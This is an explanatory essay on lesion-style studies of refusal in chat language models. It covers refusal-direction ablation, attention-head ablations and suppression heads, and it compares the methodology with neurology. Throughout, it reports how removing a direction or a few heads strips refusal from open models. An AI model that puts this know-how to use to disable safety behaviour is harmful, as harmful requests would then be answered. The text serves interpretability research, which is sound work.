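In 2024, Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Each model responded to 100 harmful requests, first intact and then with the direction removed at every layer and every token.

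The intact models refused nearly all the requests, and removing the direction lowered the refusal rate in all 13. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that the second model labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%. With 100 requests, the standard error of the 95% figure is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a 94-point fall.

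The 1% and the 15% differ because some replies were neither refusals nor harmful. One request, for example, was for proof that the Earth is flat. With its refusal direction removed, Llama-3 70B produced an offer to help, followed by an explanation that the Earth is roughly a sphere.

As described earlier, the zero used in directional ablation may be an unusual value for the model. Arditi and colleagues also subtracted the direction at its full length in one layer, which moves the activation for a typical harmful prompt to the usual value for harmless ones. In Llama-3 8B, refusals again fell to 1% and safe replies to 16%, so the loss of refusal does not depend on setting the value to zero.

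### A direction chosen for its effect

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, and five formatting tokens sit between the request and the reply, which gives 160 candidate directions, one for each layer and token. Arditi and colleagues compared them on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They kept the direction whose removal reduced refusal most among those that met their other criteria.

They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers. A direction there might only help the model produce the words that begin a refusal, such as "I". Removing it would stop the model from saying "I cannot" without affecting whatever led it to refuse. Broca similarly checked that Tan could move his tongue, to rule out paralysis as the cause of his speech loss.

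Picking the best of many candidates can make a useless one look good. Suppose none of the 160 lesions had a real effect and each had a 5% chance of changing any given reply. On average, a lesion would change 1.6 of the 32 replies to harmful requests. If the lesions acted independently, the best of the 160 would usually change five or six, but it would change only about 5% of replies to new requests. The fall from 95% to 1% in Llama-3 8B was measured on new requests and is far too large to be an artefact of selection.

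The test was also more demanding than the selection step. To save computing time, the researchers selected directions by the probability that the reply would start with a typical refusal word, but they tested them by scoring whole replies.

The experiment shows that the models contain a direction that refusal depends on under the test conditions. Testing that direction on new requests does not show that it is typical, that every difference between harmful and harmless requests matters to refusal, or that no other candidate would have worked as well. Arditi and colleagues call their result "more of an existence proof" and add that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The name "refusal direction" describes the effects of removing and adding it.

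The selected direction came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B but from layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. The researchers then removed it at every layer, so the loss of refusal does not show the layers at which refusal depends on it.

### The effect of a system prompt

Arditi and colleagues found the most important limit on their claim themselves. Developers often place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's request. The team removed the direction from six models and gave them 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt. A separate classifier counted the harmful replies:

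| Model, direction removed | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the prompt, Llama-2 7B gave no harmful answer to more than three-quarters of the requests, even though the direction had been removed from every layer. Some of those replies may not have been refusals. But the lesion was the same in both columns, and the prompt alone changed the result by 57 percentage points. The direction was close to necessary for refusal in Llama-2 without the prompt, and much less so with it.

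The wording of the default prompts does not by itself explain the difference between the models. Llama-2's prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's is only "You are a helpful assistant." But when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to the lesioned Qwen models, Qwen 7B still complied with 75.5% of requests and Qwen 14B with 78.0%.

They then tried 12 versions of the system prompt, from none at all to several sentences about ethics. Lesioned Llama-2 7B complied with 30.0% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points across the versions. For Qwen 7B, the average was 76.7% and the standard deviation was 5.9 points. Llama-2 seems to respond much more strongly to these instructions than Qwen does.

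*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model can refuse a request because the text in front of it calls for a refusal, even if nobody has trained it to refuse. The paper tested the base versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. When given written safety instructions and three example exchanges, these models answered at most 5% of the harmful requests in any test set.

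If the chat version of Llama-2 does this too, its system prompt gives it a second way to refuse that does not need the direction. The lesion would then have revealed redundancy that exists only when the prompt is present. The prompt may instead change how the model encodes refusal. Arditi and colleagues found the direction using chat formats without a system prompt, so when one is present the model may rely partly on a different direction, which the lesion left intact. Their results fit both explanations.

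### Removing one attention head

Zhou and colleagues looked for attention heads that refusal depends on. Llama-2 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in all. For each harmful request, they ablated the heads one at a time and measured how much the probabilities for the first word of the reply changed. They then ablated the head with the largest effect and let the model write a full answer.

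Ablating a single head, which holds only about 0.006% of the model's parameters, raised the average rate of harmful replies from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna 7B, another chat model built on the same base model, the rate rose from 27% to 55%.

In this version, Zhou and colleagues chose a head separately for each request and then tested it on that same request. This is a much easier test than the one Arditi and colleagues used for their direction. In a second version, they looked for one head that mattered across a whole set of harmful requests. Ablating the best one in Llama-2 raised the rate of harmful replies by 63 percentage points on one set and 58 on another. They also ablated each of the 1,024 heads in turn on both sets. Most ablations made almost no difference, and the same few heads mattered in both sets, which would be unlikely by chance.

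Ablating three heads produced an increase of 72 points, slightly more than the 68 points from ablating one. The increases were smaller with four or five heads ablated. The more heavily damaged model had started to write nonsense, which the scoring counted as harmless.

That scoring was also crude in other ways. It counted a reply as harmful if the reply was reasonably long, did not repeat itself and contained nothing from a list of words and phrases associated with refusal. A harmless but evasive answer could therefore count as harmful. The list also included ordinary words such as "However", so a harmful answer could count as harmless.

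The result also depended on context, as it had for the direction. In the main tests, Zhou and colleagues used no system prompt and a plain question-and-answer layout instead of Llama-2's own chat format. When they used the chat format with a short system prompt, the intact model gave no harmful replies and the lesioned model gave them slightly more than 30% of the time. This effect is still large, but about half the size of the one in the main tests.

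In another experiment, they replaced all the attention weights in the chat model with those of the base model, and the chat model remained almost as safe as before. So safety training had not created the important head's function. The head probably collects information that refusal uses, as the eyes collect information for reading. Removing it could therefore disrupt refusal even if the ability to refuse lies elsewhere.

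Other teams had already weakened refusal with larger lesions. Zhou and colleagues list harmful-reply rates for Llama-2 of 58% after changes to chosen layers (about 3% of its parameters) and 64% after changes to chosen neurons (about 5%). Their own lesion of three heads (0.018%) gave a rate of 72%. The similar effects of such different lesions suggest that refusal in this model depends on several parts at once, and that the head is at most one of them.

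A more recent result appears to contradict the single-head finding. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, ablated each of the 336 attention heads in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, and no ablation reduced refusal.

### Two ways to remove a head

Both studies ablated heads one at a time, so the number of heads ablated at once cannot explain the disagreement. The models differ in family and size, which may matter, but Zhou and colleagues got a similar disagreement within a single model by changing only the kind of ablation.

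Silencing a head multiplies its output by a number close to zero, so the head writes almost nothing to the residual stream. Making its attention uniform doesn't scale down the output but gives every token the same weight, so the head writes an average of everything in the request.

Suppose a request has five tokens and one of them signals harm. The head normally gives that token 96% of its attention and each of the others 1%. If that token would contribute 10 units of "harm" at full attention and the others none, the head writes 9.6 units. With uniform attention, each token gets 20% and the head writes 2 units. When silenced, the head writes 0.

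If only the lost harm signal mattered, silencing should weaken refusal at least as much as uniform attention. The table shows the change in the rate of harmful replies, in percentage points, after each kind of ablation of one head:

| Model | Test set | Uniform attention | Silenced output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Malicious Instruct | +63 | +1 |
| Llama-2 7B | JailbreakBench | +58 | −1 |
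| Vicuna 7B | Malicious Instruct | +13 | +11 |
| Vicuna 7B | JailbreakBench | +24 | +16 |

Silencing one head in Llama-2 had essentially no effect on refusal. The comparison between ablation methods is imperfect because Zhou and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each method, and the two top-ten lists for Llama-2 hardly overlapped. The table therefore compares each method's top-ranked head, and these may be different heads. The ranking was also based on changes in the model's last-layer activations, so it could have missed a head whose silencing would have stopped refusal.

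Zhou and colleagues conclude that the important heads extract harmful content from the request, and that uniform attention prevents this. They suggest that silencing a head has less effect because other parts of the model carry overlapping information. But it is unclear why those parts would make up for a silenced head and not for one with uniform attention.

The reason may be that the head still writes an average, which later layers would rarely have received from it during training and which could disrupt them. Neurologists draw a similar distinction between dead brain tissue and tissue that fires abnormally, as in epilepsy. Abnormal firing can disrupt regions that would have functioned without any input from the damaged one. On this interpretation, the 63-point increase shows that a malfunctioning head can stop refusal, but not that refusal needs the head.

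Some evidence also suggests redundancy. When Zhou and colleagues chose the heads separately for each request, silencing one head in Llama-2 raised the rate of harmful replies by only 7 and 3 percentage points on the two test sets, while silencing three raised it by 32 and 41. This is the pattern expected if several heads can each do enough to keep the model refusing.

The Qwen result is therefore easier to reconcile with Llama-2 than it first appears, because it resembles what happened in Llama-2 when one head was silent. The model also matters, since the gap between the two ablation methods was much smaller in Vicuna than in Llama-2. Separating the effects of method and model would require both kinds of ablation on every head of both models.

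Even if removing heads one at a time never changed the refusal rate, refusal could still depend on a pair of heads in which either is enough. A model with 336 heads has 56,280 possible pairs. Removing one head may also weaken the model's tendency to refuse without changing the refusal rate, if that tendency was far above the threshold for refusal.

### Removals that increase refusal

Every effective lesion described so far has weakened refusal. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, October 2025) reports lesions that appear to strengthen it in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

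The team trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse, then applied the classifier to each token of the thinking. In models with poor safety records, the predicted chance of refusal rose as the model worked through a harmful request and stayed high for most of the thinking. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that marks the end of the thinking, and the model complied. Reasoning models with good safety records showed little or no drop.

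To find the cause of the drop, Yin and colleagues passed the output of each attention head at that point through the classifier separately. Most heads had little effect, but a few pushed strongly against refusal. They called these refusal suppression heads and removed them, rescaling what was left to keep the overall size of the output stable.

The researchers tried cut-offs of 1%, 3% and 10% for deciding which heads to silence. At 10%, the classifier's refusal score more than doubled. This is weak evidence by itself, because they had picked the heads for lowering that same score. The models' replies are a better test. Before any heads were silenced, two of the models, trained on the written reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to about 32% and 31% of direct harmful requests. Silencing the heads at the 3% cut-off was enough to bring that rate below 10%.

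Yin and colleagues infer from this that refusal increased, but they measured harmful output, which also falls when a damaged model writes nonsense. They left out the 10% cut-off when they tested full replies because ablating many heads can make a model's text collapse. Another of their experiments supports the inference without ablating any heads. When they cut the thinking short and made the model answer at once, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

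### Patients who improve after a lesion

Neurologists have known of similar cases for decades. Damage to one side of a cat's visual cortex can make the animal ignore things on the opposite side. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which a second lesion, in the superior colliculus of the midbrain, reversed this deficit. The paper also cites a human patient who ignored the left side of space after damage to the right parietal lobe and recovered after a second lesion in the left frontal lobe.

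The neuropsychologist Narinder Kapur called such effects "paradoxical functional facilitation" in 1996. *Paradoxical functional facilitation and recovery in neurological and psychiatric conditions* (Kapur, 2011) includes recovery after a second lesion among them.

A first lesion can also raise people's performance above normal. *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* cites a study of a matchstick puzzle that requires solvers to drop a natural assumption. The puzzle was solved by 82% of patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobes, compared with 43% of healthy people. These patients are a closer parallel to the suppression heads than the cats are, since the reasoning models had no earlier lesion to reverse. Training in reasoning might have acted as the first lesion, but Yin and colleagues did not test that.

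One explanation for these effects is disinhibition, in which a lesion removes something that was suppressing another part. *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* gives this as a possible reason why some patients start to paint compulsively as the front of the brain degenerates. The degenerating areas may normally suppress the visual areas behind them.

The other main explanation is that the second lesion helps the brain relearn. Sajid and colleagues simulated this with a model that repeated words it heard. The intact model was right 95% of the time. Weakening the connections between its regions reduced accuracy to 62%. A mild second lesion, to connections within a region, raised accuracy to 84.5%, because the model learned more from its mistakes. A severe second lesion reduced it to 34%.

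Relearning cannot explain the result in the reasoning models, because their weights did not change after the lesion. Disinhibition can explain it, and *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* shows that disinhibition alone can reverse a lesion's effect. In a fixed network of 19 neurons, a second lesion reversed the effect of the first, with no learning after either lesion. The network was produced by simulated evolution, which had left in place an input that made one part too active and added a loop that counteracted it. Lesions to opposing parts could therefore cancel out.

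These cases undermine the assumption that every part of a system either contributes to a behaviour or has no effect on it. The double dissociation argument in the previous section relied on a version of it, that having less of a resource never improves performance. If parts can also work against a behaviour, a lesion that changes nothing is harder to interpret.

Suppose head A adds 6 points to a model's tendency to refuse, head B subtracts 5, and the model refuses if the total is at least 3. The intact model has a total of 1 and complies. Ablating B raises the total to 6, and the model refuses. Ablating A lowers it to −5, and the model still complies. A researcher who ablated only A would conclude that A has nothing to do with refusal, although it is the only head that promotes refusal. Ablating a whole layer that contains both heads gives a total of 0, and the model still complies. Ablating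 A stops the model from refusing only if B has already been ablated.

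## How can a lost ability to refuse be told from general damage?

If a lesion lowers a model's refusal rate from 95% to zero, the model may have lost the ability to refuse, or it may have lost the ability to write sentences, since a model that outputs nonsense doesn't refuse either. Similarly, a patient in a coma fails every language test, but this doesn't show that the damage hit a language area.

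Researchers distinguish a lost ability to refuse from general damage with a specificity test, which uses both harmful and harmless requests. If the model has lost only the ability to refuse, it should give coherent answers to harmful requests it previously refused, and its behaviour on harmless requests should not change.

Losing the ability to refuse can also change a model's behaviour on harmless requests, because chat models wrongly refuse some of them. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, therefore sorted their test prompts into four groups of 50: harmful prompts that the intact model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, harmless prompts that it refused, and harmless prompts that it answered. When they removed a direction derived from safety refusals, the wrongful refusals of harmless prompts fell almost to zero. This change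 is expected from a loss of refusal, whereas general damage would show up in the harmless prompts that the intact model had answered properly.

Arditi and colleagues built a small version of the test into their choice of direction. They compared the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to 32 harmless requests, with and without each candidate lesion. The measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q are identical and grows as they differ:

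KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

They rejected any candidate with an average divergence of 0.1 or more. Suppose the intact model starts its reply with "Sure" 90% of the time and with one other word the rest of the time. A lesion that lowers that figure to 75% gives a divergence of 0.07 and passes, while one that lowers it to 70% gives 0.12 and fails. The rule catches gross damage, but it can miss a model that starts a reply normally and then becomes incoherent.

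### Scoring the replies of a damaged model

Suppose a lesion damages a model so badly that it answers 100 harmful requests with random characters. A phrase matcher that looks for apologies would count no refusals, and a safety classifier would label all 100 replies safe. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) instructed its judge model to count empty or gibberish output as refusal, so that judge should count 100 refusals. The rule suited that study, which only needed to discard unusable text. In a lesion study, it would make a broken model look very cautious, so nonsense needs its own category.

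Phrase matching also misses refusals that contain no stock phrase. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), Llama 2 opened its refusals so predictably that checking the first few words was enough to detect them, but Qwen 3 starts its written thinking with "Okay" whether or not it goes on to refuse. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or giving the state's version of events. If a lesion turned "I cannot help with that" into a polite change of subject, a phrase matcher would record a loss of refusal.

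Judge models are imperfect but can outperform keyword matching, as one did in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, two judges agreed only 84% of the time and neither was clearly better, so the paper reports both scores as a range. Disagreement on that scale can't explain a fall from 95% to 1%, but it could easily produce or hide a change of five points. Small models' responses are especially hard to classify, even for human labellers, because they often agree to help and then say nothing useful.

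A safety classifier is the wrong tool for measuring refusals of harmless requests, because "I can't help with that" is a safe reply even to a question about gardening. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared a safety classifier with phrase matching on harmless prompts and found that the classifier usually understated refusals in fine-tuned models. The base model was the exception, with a refusal rate of 3.2% by the classifier and 0.4% by phrase matching, probably because base models have not learned the stock refusal phrases. A lesion study may therefore need one measure of refusal for harmful requests and another for harmless ones.

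### What else changes when the refusal direction goes

Arditi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks on their models with and without the refusal direction. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, ARC of school science questions, and GSM8K of arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. The table shows the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family:

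| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The first three columns are close to what the specificity test requires. Some smaller models did worse, and Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K. The team ran the benchmarks without the chat formatting it used for the refusal tests, so it measured side effects and refusal under somewhat different conditions.

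TruthfulQA scores, by contrast, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. If the lesion had no effect on these scores and each was equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would fall about once in 8,000 tries.

A change in TruthfulQA answers after ablation could reflect general damage or loss of the function the lesion was meant to remove. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The intact Llama-3 8B rejected the premise. Without the refusal direction, it said there was no definitive proof, then offered reasons why a government might hide the truth. Rejecting a false premise is a little like declining a request, so removing the refusal direction could affect both.

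Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's safety training lowered its TruthfulQA score. Two quite different ways of weakening refusal thus had the same side effect, which is easier to explain if the benchmark partly measures something that refusal also uses. But the model can still correct a false premise after ablation, since Llama-3 70B still explained that the Earth is round. Scores by topic would help separate a shared function from damage. A loss concentrated in questions about conspiracies and stereotypes is probably part of the same function, while an equally large loss on questions about cooking or geography looks more like damage. Arditi and colleagues discuss individual questions but don't give scores by topic, so a shared function is the better guess but isn't established.

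Harmless text can also distinguish two lesions that look identical on harmful requests. In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction and subtracting it at full length both cut refusals to 1%. Each model was then tested on predicting the intact model's answers to 100 harmless instructions. The typical probability given to the next token, converted from the reported losses, was 82% for the intact model, 81% after removal and 64% after subtraction. Subtraction moves harmless activations as far as harmful ones, into a region where activations rarely fall.

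### Lesions that miss their target

A lesion can also remove something other than its intended target. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that was supposed to zero one attention head at a time. Each head in a layer produces its own block of numbers. The model places these blocks side by side and multiplies them by one matrix, the output projection, which mixes them before the result enters the residual stream. To remove a head, the code has to zero its block before the projection. This code zeroed a block of the same size after the projection, so it removed part of every head's contribution without fully removing any one head's.

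Suppose two heads produce 4 and 2, and the projection outputs their sum and difference, (6, 2). Zeroing the first head before the projection gives (2, −2). Zeroing the first number of the projection's output instead gives (0, 2), which doesn't match the result of removing the first head or the second.

Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Each prompt listed four words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. The effects of the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and they shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty code ran without errors and produced a plausible ranking, so a researcher could not have spotted the fault from its output. Huang's own code first tests that the lesion zeroes only the intended block.

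### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no lesion could lower its score, and an unchanged score would not be evidence that a lesion spared arithmetic. The benchmarks in the refusal study have a milder form of this problem. Gemma 2B scored 36.9% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so its score could fall only about 12 points before reaching chance.

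GPT-2 was right 99.5% of the time on the copying task, so a lesion could do real harm without changing its score. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, which can change even when accuracy doesn't. A refusal rate can hide harm in the same way. If a model that always picks the more likely reply goes from a 99.9% chance of refusing to a 60% chance, it still refuses every time.

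But a continuous measure can move a long way while behaviour stays put. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied models that take spoken requests. They measured a margin at the first token of the reply: positive if words that typically open a refusal are likelier than words that open an answer, negative if the reverse. In four models, removing a direction at one layer lowered the margin by similar amounts, yet the share of refusals that became harmful answers ranged from 75% to none:

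| Model | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The starting margins may explain this. Subtracting the change from them leaves Qwen and Voxtral slightly below zero and Ultravox and DeSTA above it. This calculation is only rough because the first two columns come from separate runs, but the result is what a ceiling effect would look like. A study that reported only the margin would have found the lesion about equally effective in all four models.

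### Which lesion to compare with

Refusal might be more fragile than other abilities, so that almost any damage of the right size would remove it first. Ruling this out requires a matched control, not just a comparison of harmful and harmless requests.

Huang used half of the copying examples to pick the five heads with the largest effects, then tested those heads on the other half. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads. Four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, where damage can spread to all later layers, so Huang also drew 1,000 random sets with as many heads in each layer as the chosen set. Ablating these lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.051. No random set of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five.

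So these heads matter more to copying than other heads do, but the evidence that they matter more to copying than to arithmetic was weak. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, but about 8% of random sets had a difference at least that large. In a rerun with more examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets had one at least as large.

Removing a random direction, the obvious control for ablating a fitted direction, is too weak a test. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,000 of an activation's squared length, so removing it leaves the activation almost unchanged. In Foo and Lee's main model, removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02, while removing the fitted direction changed it by 7.10.

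A structure-matched control is harder to pass. Foo and Lee split harmless prompts into two sets and used the same method to fit a direction to the difference between them. Eight such directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. A direction fitted to any real difference between prompts evidently changes the margin more than a random one.

Foo and Lee's original harmless prompts also came from templates, while the harmful ones had natural wording, so the fitted direction could reflect wording as well as harm. When they refitted it with naturally worded harmless prompts, its effect fell from 7.10 to 1.79, slightly less than the largest effect of a harmless-versus-harmless direction. The refitted effect and the harmless-versus-harmless effect come from separate checks, but together they make 7.10 a poor estimate of how much of the margin depends on harm. Foo and Lee call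 the direction "refusal-linked rather than harmfulness-specific".

### Activations the model never meets

All these controls assume that the lesioned model is still recognisably the model under study. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows how easily an intervention produces activations that no ordinary input would. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, and two inputs give the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a researcher copies the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0), the result is (1, 1). Both coordinates are normal, but the point is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

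A strange activation is sometimes harmless because later layers ignore how it differs from normal ones. In what Grant and colleagues call "pernicious" cases, it disrupts later computation or activates a pathway that normal inputs never use.

Directional ablation, which sets the component along a direction to zero, can itself damage a model's output. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, applied it to an RWKV model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, and got strings of random characters. When they instead set the component to its average on harmless requests, the model wrote coherent text. They attributed the difference to ablation being too strong an intervention in that model. A researcher who tried only ablation and measured refusal by counting apologies would have reported a complete loss of refusal.

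A coherent answer produced by the wrong mechanism is harder to detect than nonsense. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test for this case. They planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but they could activate when an intervention pushed activations out of their normal range. The interventions were meant to switch an answer from "is" to "are", or from "he" to "she". Liu and Chen turned the planted pathways off and checked whether the switch still happened, to identify which successful switches had depended on them.

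Distrusting interventions that land far from normal activations worked worse than guessing as a safeguard on the he/she task. Liu and Chen tested two measures of this distance by comparing interventions that succeeded by the wrong route with ones that succeeded by the right route. The wrong-route successes were rated farther from normal in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. They therefore tended to look more normal than the right-route ones, at least at the point of intervention.

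A check further downstream worked better. It forces later neurons back into their range in normal runs and measures how much of the answer survives. The check scored 82% or more when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models.

In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. On the is/are task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did when the search for an effective direction had to avoid the places where the real signal lay. The main risk seems to come from searching hard for a direction that works. The refusal direction is less exposed to this risk than a direction optimised for its effect, because it is a difference between two averages, picked from a modest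 number of candidates. However, Liu and Chen did not study refusal, and an intervention that passes the specificity test may still work by a wrong route.

### Strokes follow blood vessels

Unwanted damage is also a problem in neurology. Mah and colleagues measured it using scans of 581 strokes. They pretended that an ability depended on a single point in the brain, labelled every patient with damage there as impaired, and ran the standard point-by-point analysis. They then measured the distance between the true point and the centre of the region the analysis found. Over 90,469 points, the average error was 15.7 mm, enough to put a function in the wrong lobe.

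The errors followed the layout of the brain's arteries. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* describes a point with no role in an ability as "parasitically" associated with it when the same strokes tend to damage both that point and one the ability depends on. Adding more patients does not help, because their arteries run the same way. When Mah and colleagues made an ability depend on either of two separate areas, the analysis pointed mostly to a third, unrelated area. An earlier study of real patients had identified that area as the source of spatial neglect, the failure to notice one side of the world.

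Multivariate methods analyse the whole pattern of damage at once. They recovered both areas in that simulation, and *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* also found them more accurate. *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* (Moore, Rorden and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from 384,780 simulated analyses of scans from 959 patients. Even with the best point-by-point design, 84% of the points flagged as important lay outside the true area. In a matched comparison, multivariate methods flagged fewer wrong points, but their significant results overlapped the true area only 44% of the time, compared with 53% for point-by-point methods.

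Unlike strokes, lesions in a language model don't follow arteries, and a researcher can make a thousand control lesions of the same size, which no neurologist can do. But the lesions can still follow the wrong boundaries. In the code that Huang audited, the damage followed the order of numbers in an array. Correlations in the prompts can also mislead, much as arteries do. In Foo and Lee's data, harmful content came with natural wording, and more prompts from the same templates would have repeated the bias. A neurologist has to wait for patients with different strokes, but Foo and Lee could write new prompts and run the same model again.

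## Is any one part enough to make the model refuse?

In most of the refusal experiments so far, researchers removed part of a model and checked whether the model stopped refusing. In the reverse experiment, they give the model a harmless request, switch a part on, and check whether the model refuses. If it does, that part is sufficient for refusal under the conditions of the test.

### Adding the refusal direction

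Arditi and colleagues ran this test on the same 13 chat models. While each model answered 100 harmless instructions, they added the refusal direction, at its full length, at every token but only in the layer the direction came from. Their ablation had covered every layer, but adding the direction in one layer can be enough because all later layers read the altered residual stream.

The models normally answer such instructions but refused them when the direction was added. One instruction asked Gemma 7B for three benefits of yoga for physical health. The intact model's list included greater flexibility and less back pain. With the direction added, the model refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

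These 100 instructions were not used to choose the direction, so selection is unlikely to explain the effect. The result shows that the later layers produce a refusal when the direction is added, but not which components write the direction when the model reads a harmful request, because the addition bypasses all of them.

### Six attention heads in Llama-2

In 2023, two members of the same team had looked for those components in the chat version of Llama-2 7B. Each of their requests began "Tell me how to make" and ended with one of 16 harmless objects, such as a pie or a teddy bear, or one of 16 dangerous ones. They measured refusal by how much higher the model scored "Sorry" than "Sure" as the first word of its reply.

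Researchers ran the model on a dangerous request and saved its activations. They then ran it on a harmless request about a pie and replaced chosen activations with the saved ones. Two of the effects were unsurprising. Replacing the activations at the object's token in an early layer makes the model process the request as if it named the dangerous object, and replacing those at the last token in a late layer copies over the answer the model had already worked out for the dangerous request.

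A third effect came from one of the formatting tokens after the request, which also carried a signal in layers 5 to 15. Overwriting the residual stream at that token in layer 9 made the model refuse to explain how to make "a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". The model still identified pie as the subject of the request, but treated it as dangerous.

Most of this signal came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six of the model's 1,024 heads stood out. Overwriting only those six had a milder effect. The model said it was happy to help, warned that it could not provide a pie recipe involving drugs or underage labour, and then began to describe an ordinary one. The model refused outright when the researchers doubled the strength of the six heads' outputs.

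They then tested whether these heads were necessary for refusal. On dangerous requests, they replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a harmless request, and in a separate test they ablated the heads. The model still refused strongly in both tests. The heads were sufficient for refusal, at least at double strength, but not necessary, so the model must have had other routes to refusal.

The direction and the heads gave different results in this model too. Subtracting the heads' average signal from the residual stream stopped refusal, but silencing the heads did not. Subtraction can also offset what other components write along the same direction, while silencing the heads leaves those contributions in place.

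This preliminary experiment used requests with one wording and no system prompt, but the researchers repeated the analysis with other prompt formats and found four heads that mattered in all of them.

### Switching on part of a brain

Surgeons can run a similar test on awake patients. A weak electric current applied to the motor cortex can make a patient's hand twitch without the patient intending to move it. This shows that activity there can cause movement, but not that voluntary movements begin there. The current also excites nerve fibres that pass through the area, and the twitch depends on a working spinal cord and muscles.

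Research on memory offers a closer parallel to the six heads. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, is sufficient for memory retrieval, although researchers had argued in several studies that it is not necessary. Someone who relied only on those studies might never have tested whether it is sufficient. According to the paper, such results show that an area is dispensable under a defined set of conditions, but it may still be important under others.

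Neuroscientists often describe a brain area or a group of neurons as "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour, as Arditi and colleagues describe their direction. In 2018, Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara argued that biologists should drop the phrase. In logic, it means "if and only if", as in "a polygon is a square if and only if it has four equal sides and four equal angles". Genes and neurons rarely meet this standard, since a behaviour may have several possible causes. The Yoshiharas preferred "indispensable" and "inducing". By their count, reported in The Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018), only three "command neurons" met both criteria: one each in a lobster, a sea slug and a fruit fly.

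Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that biologists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, not as a definition. Nobody who calls a gene sufficient for a process means that it would work in a test tube of water. They seem right on this point, and changing the words would not change the experimental results.

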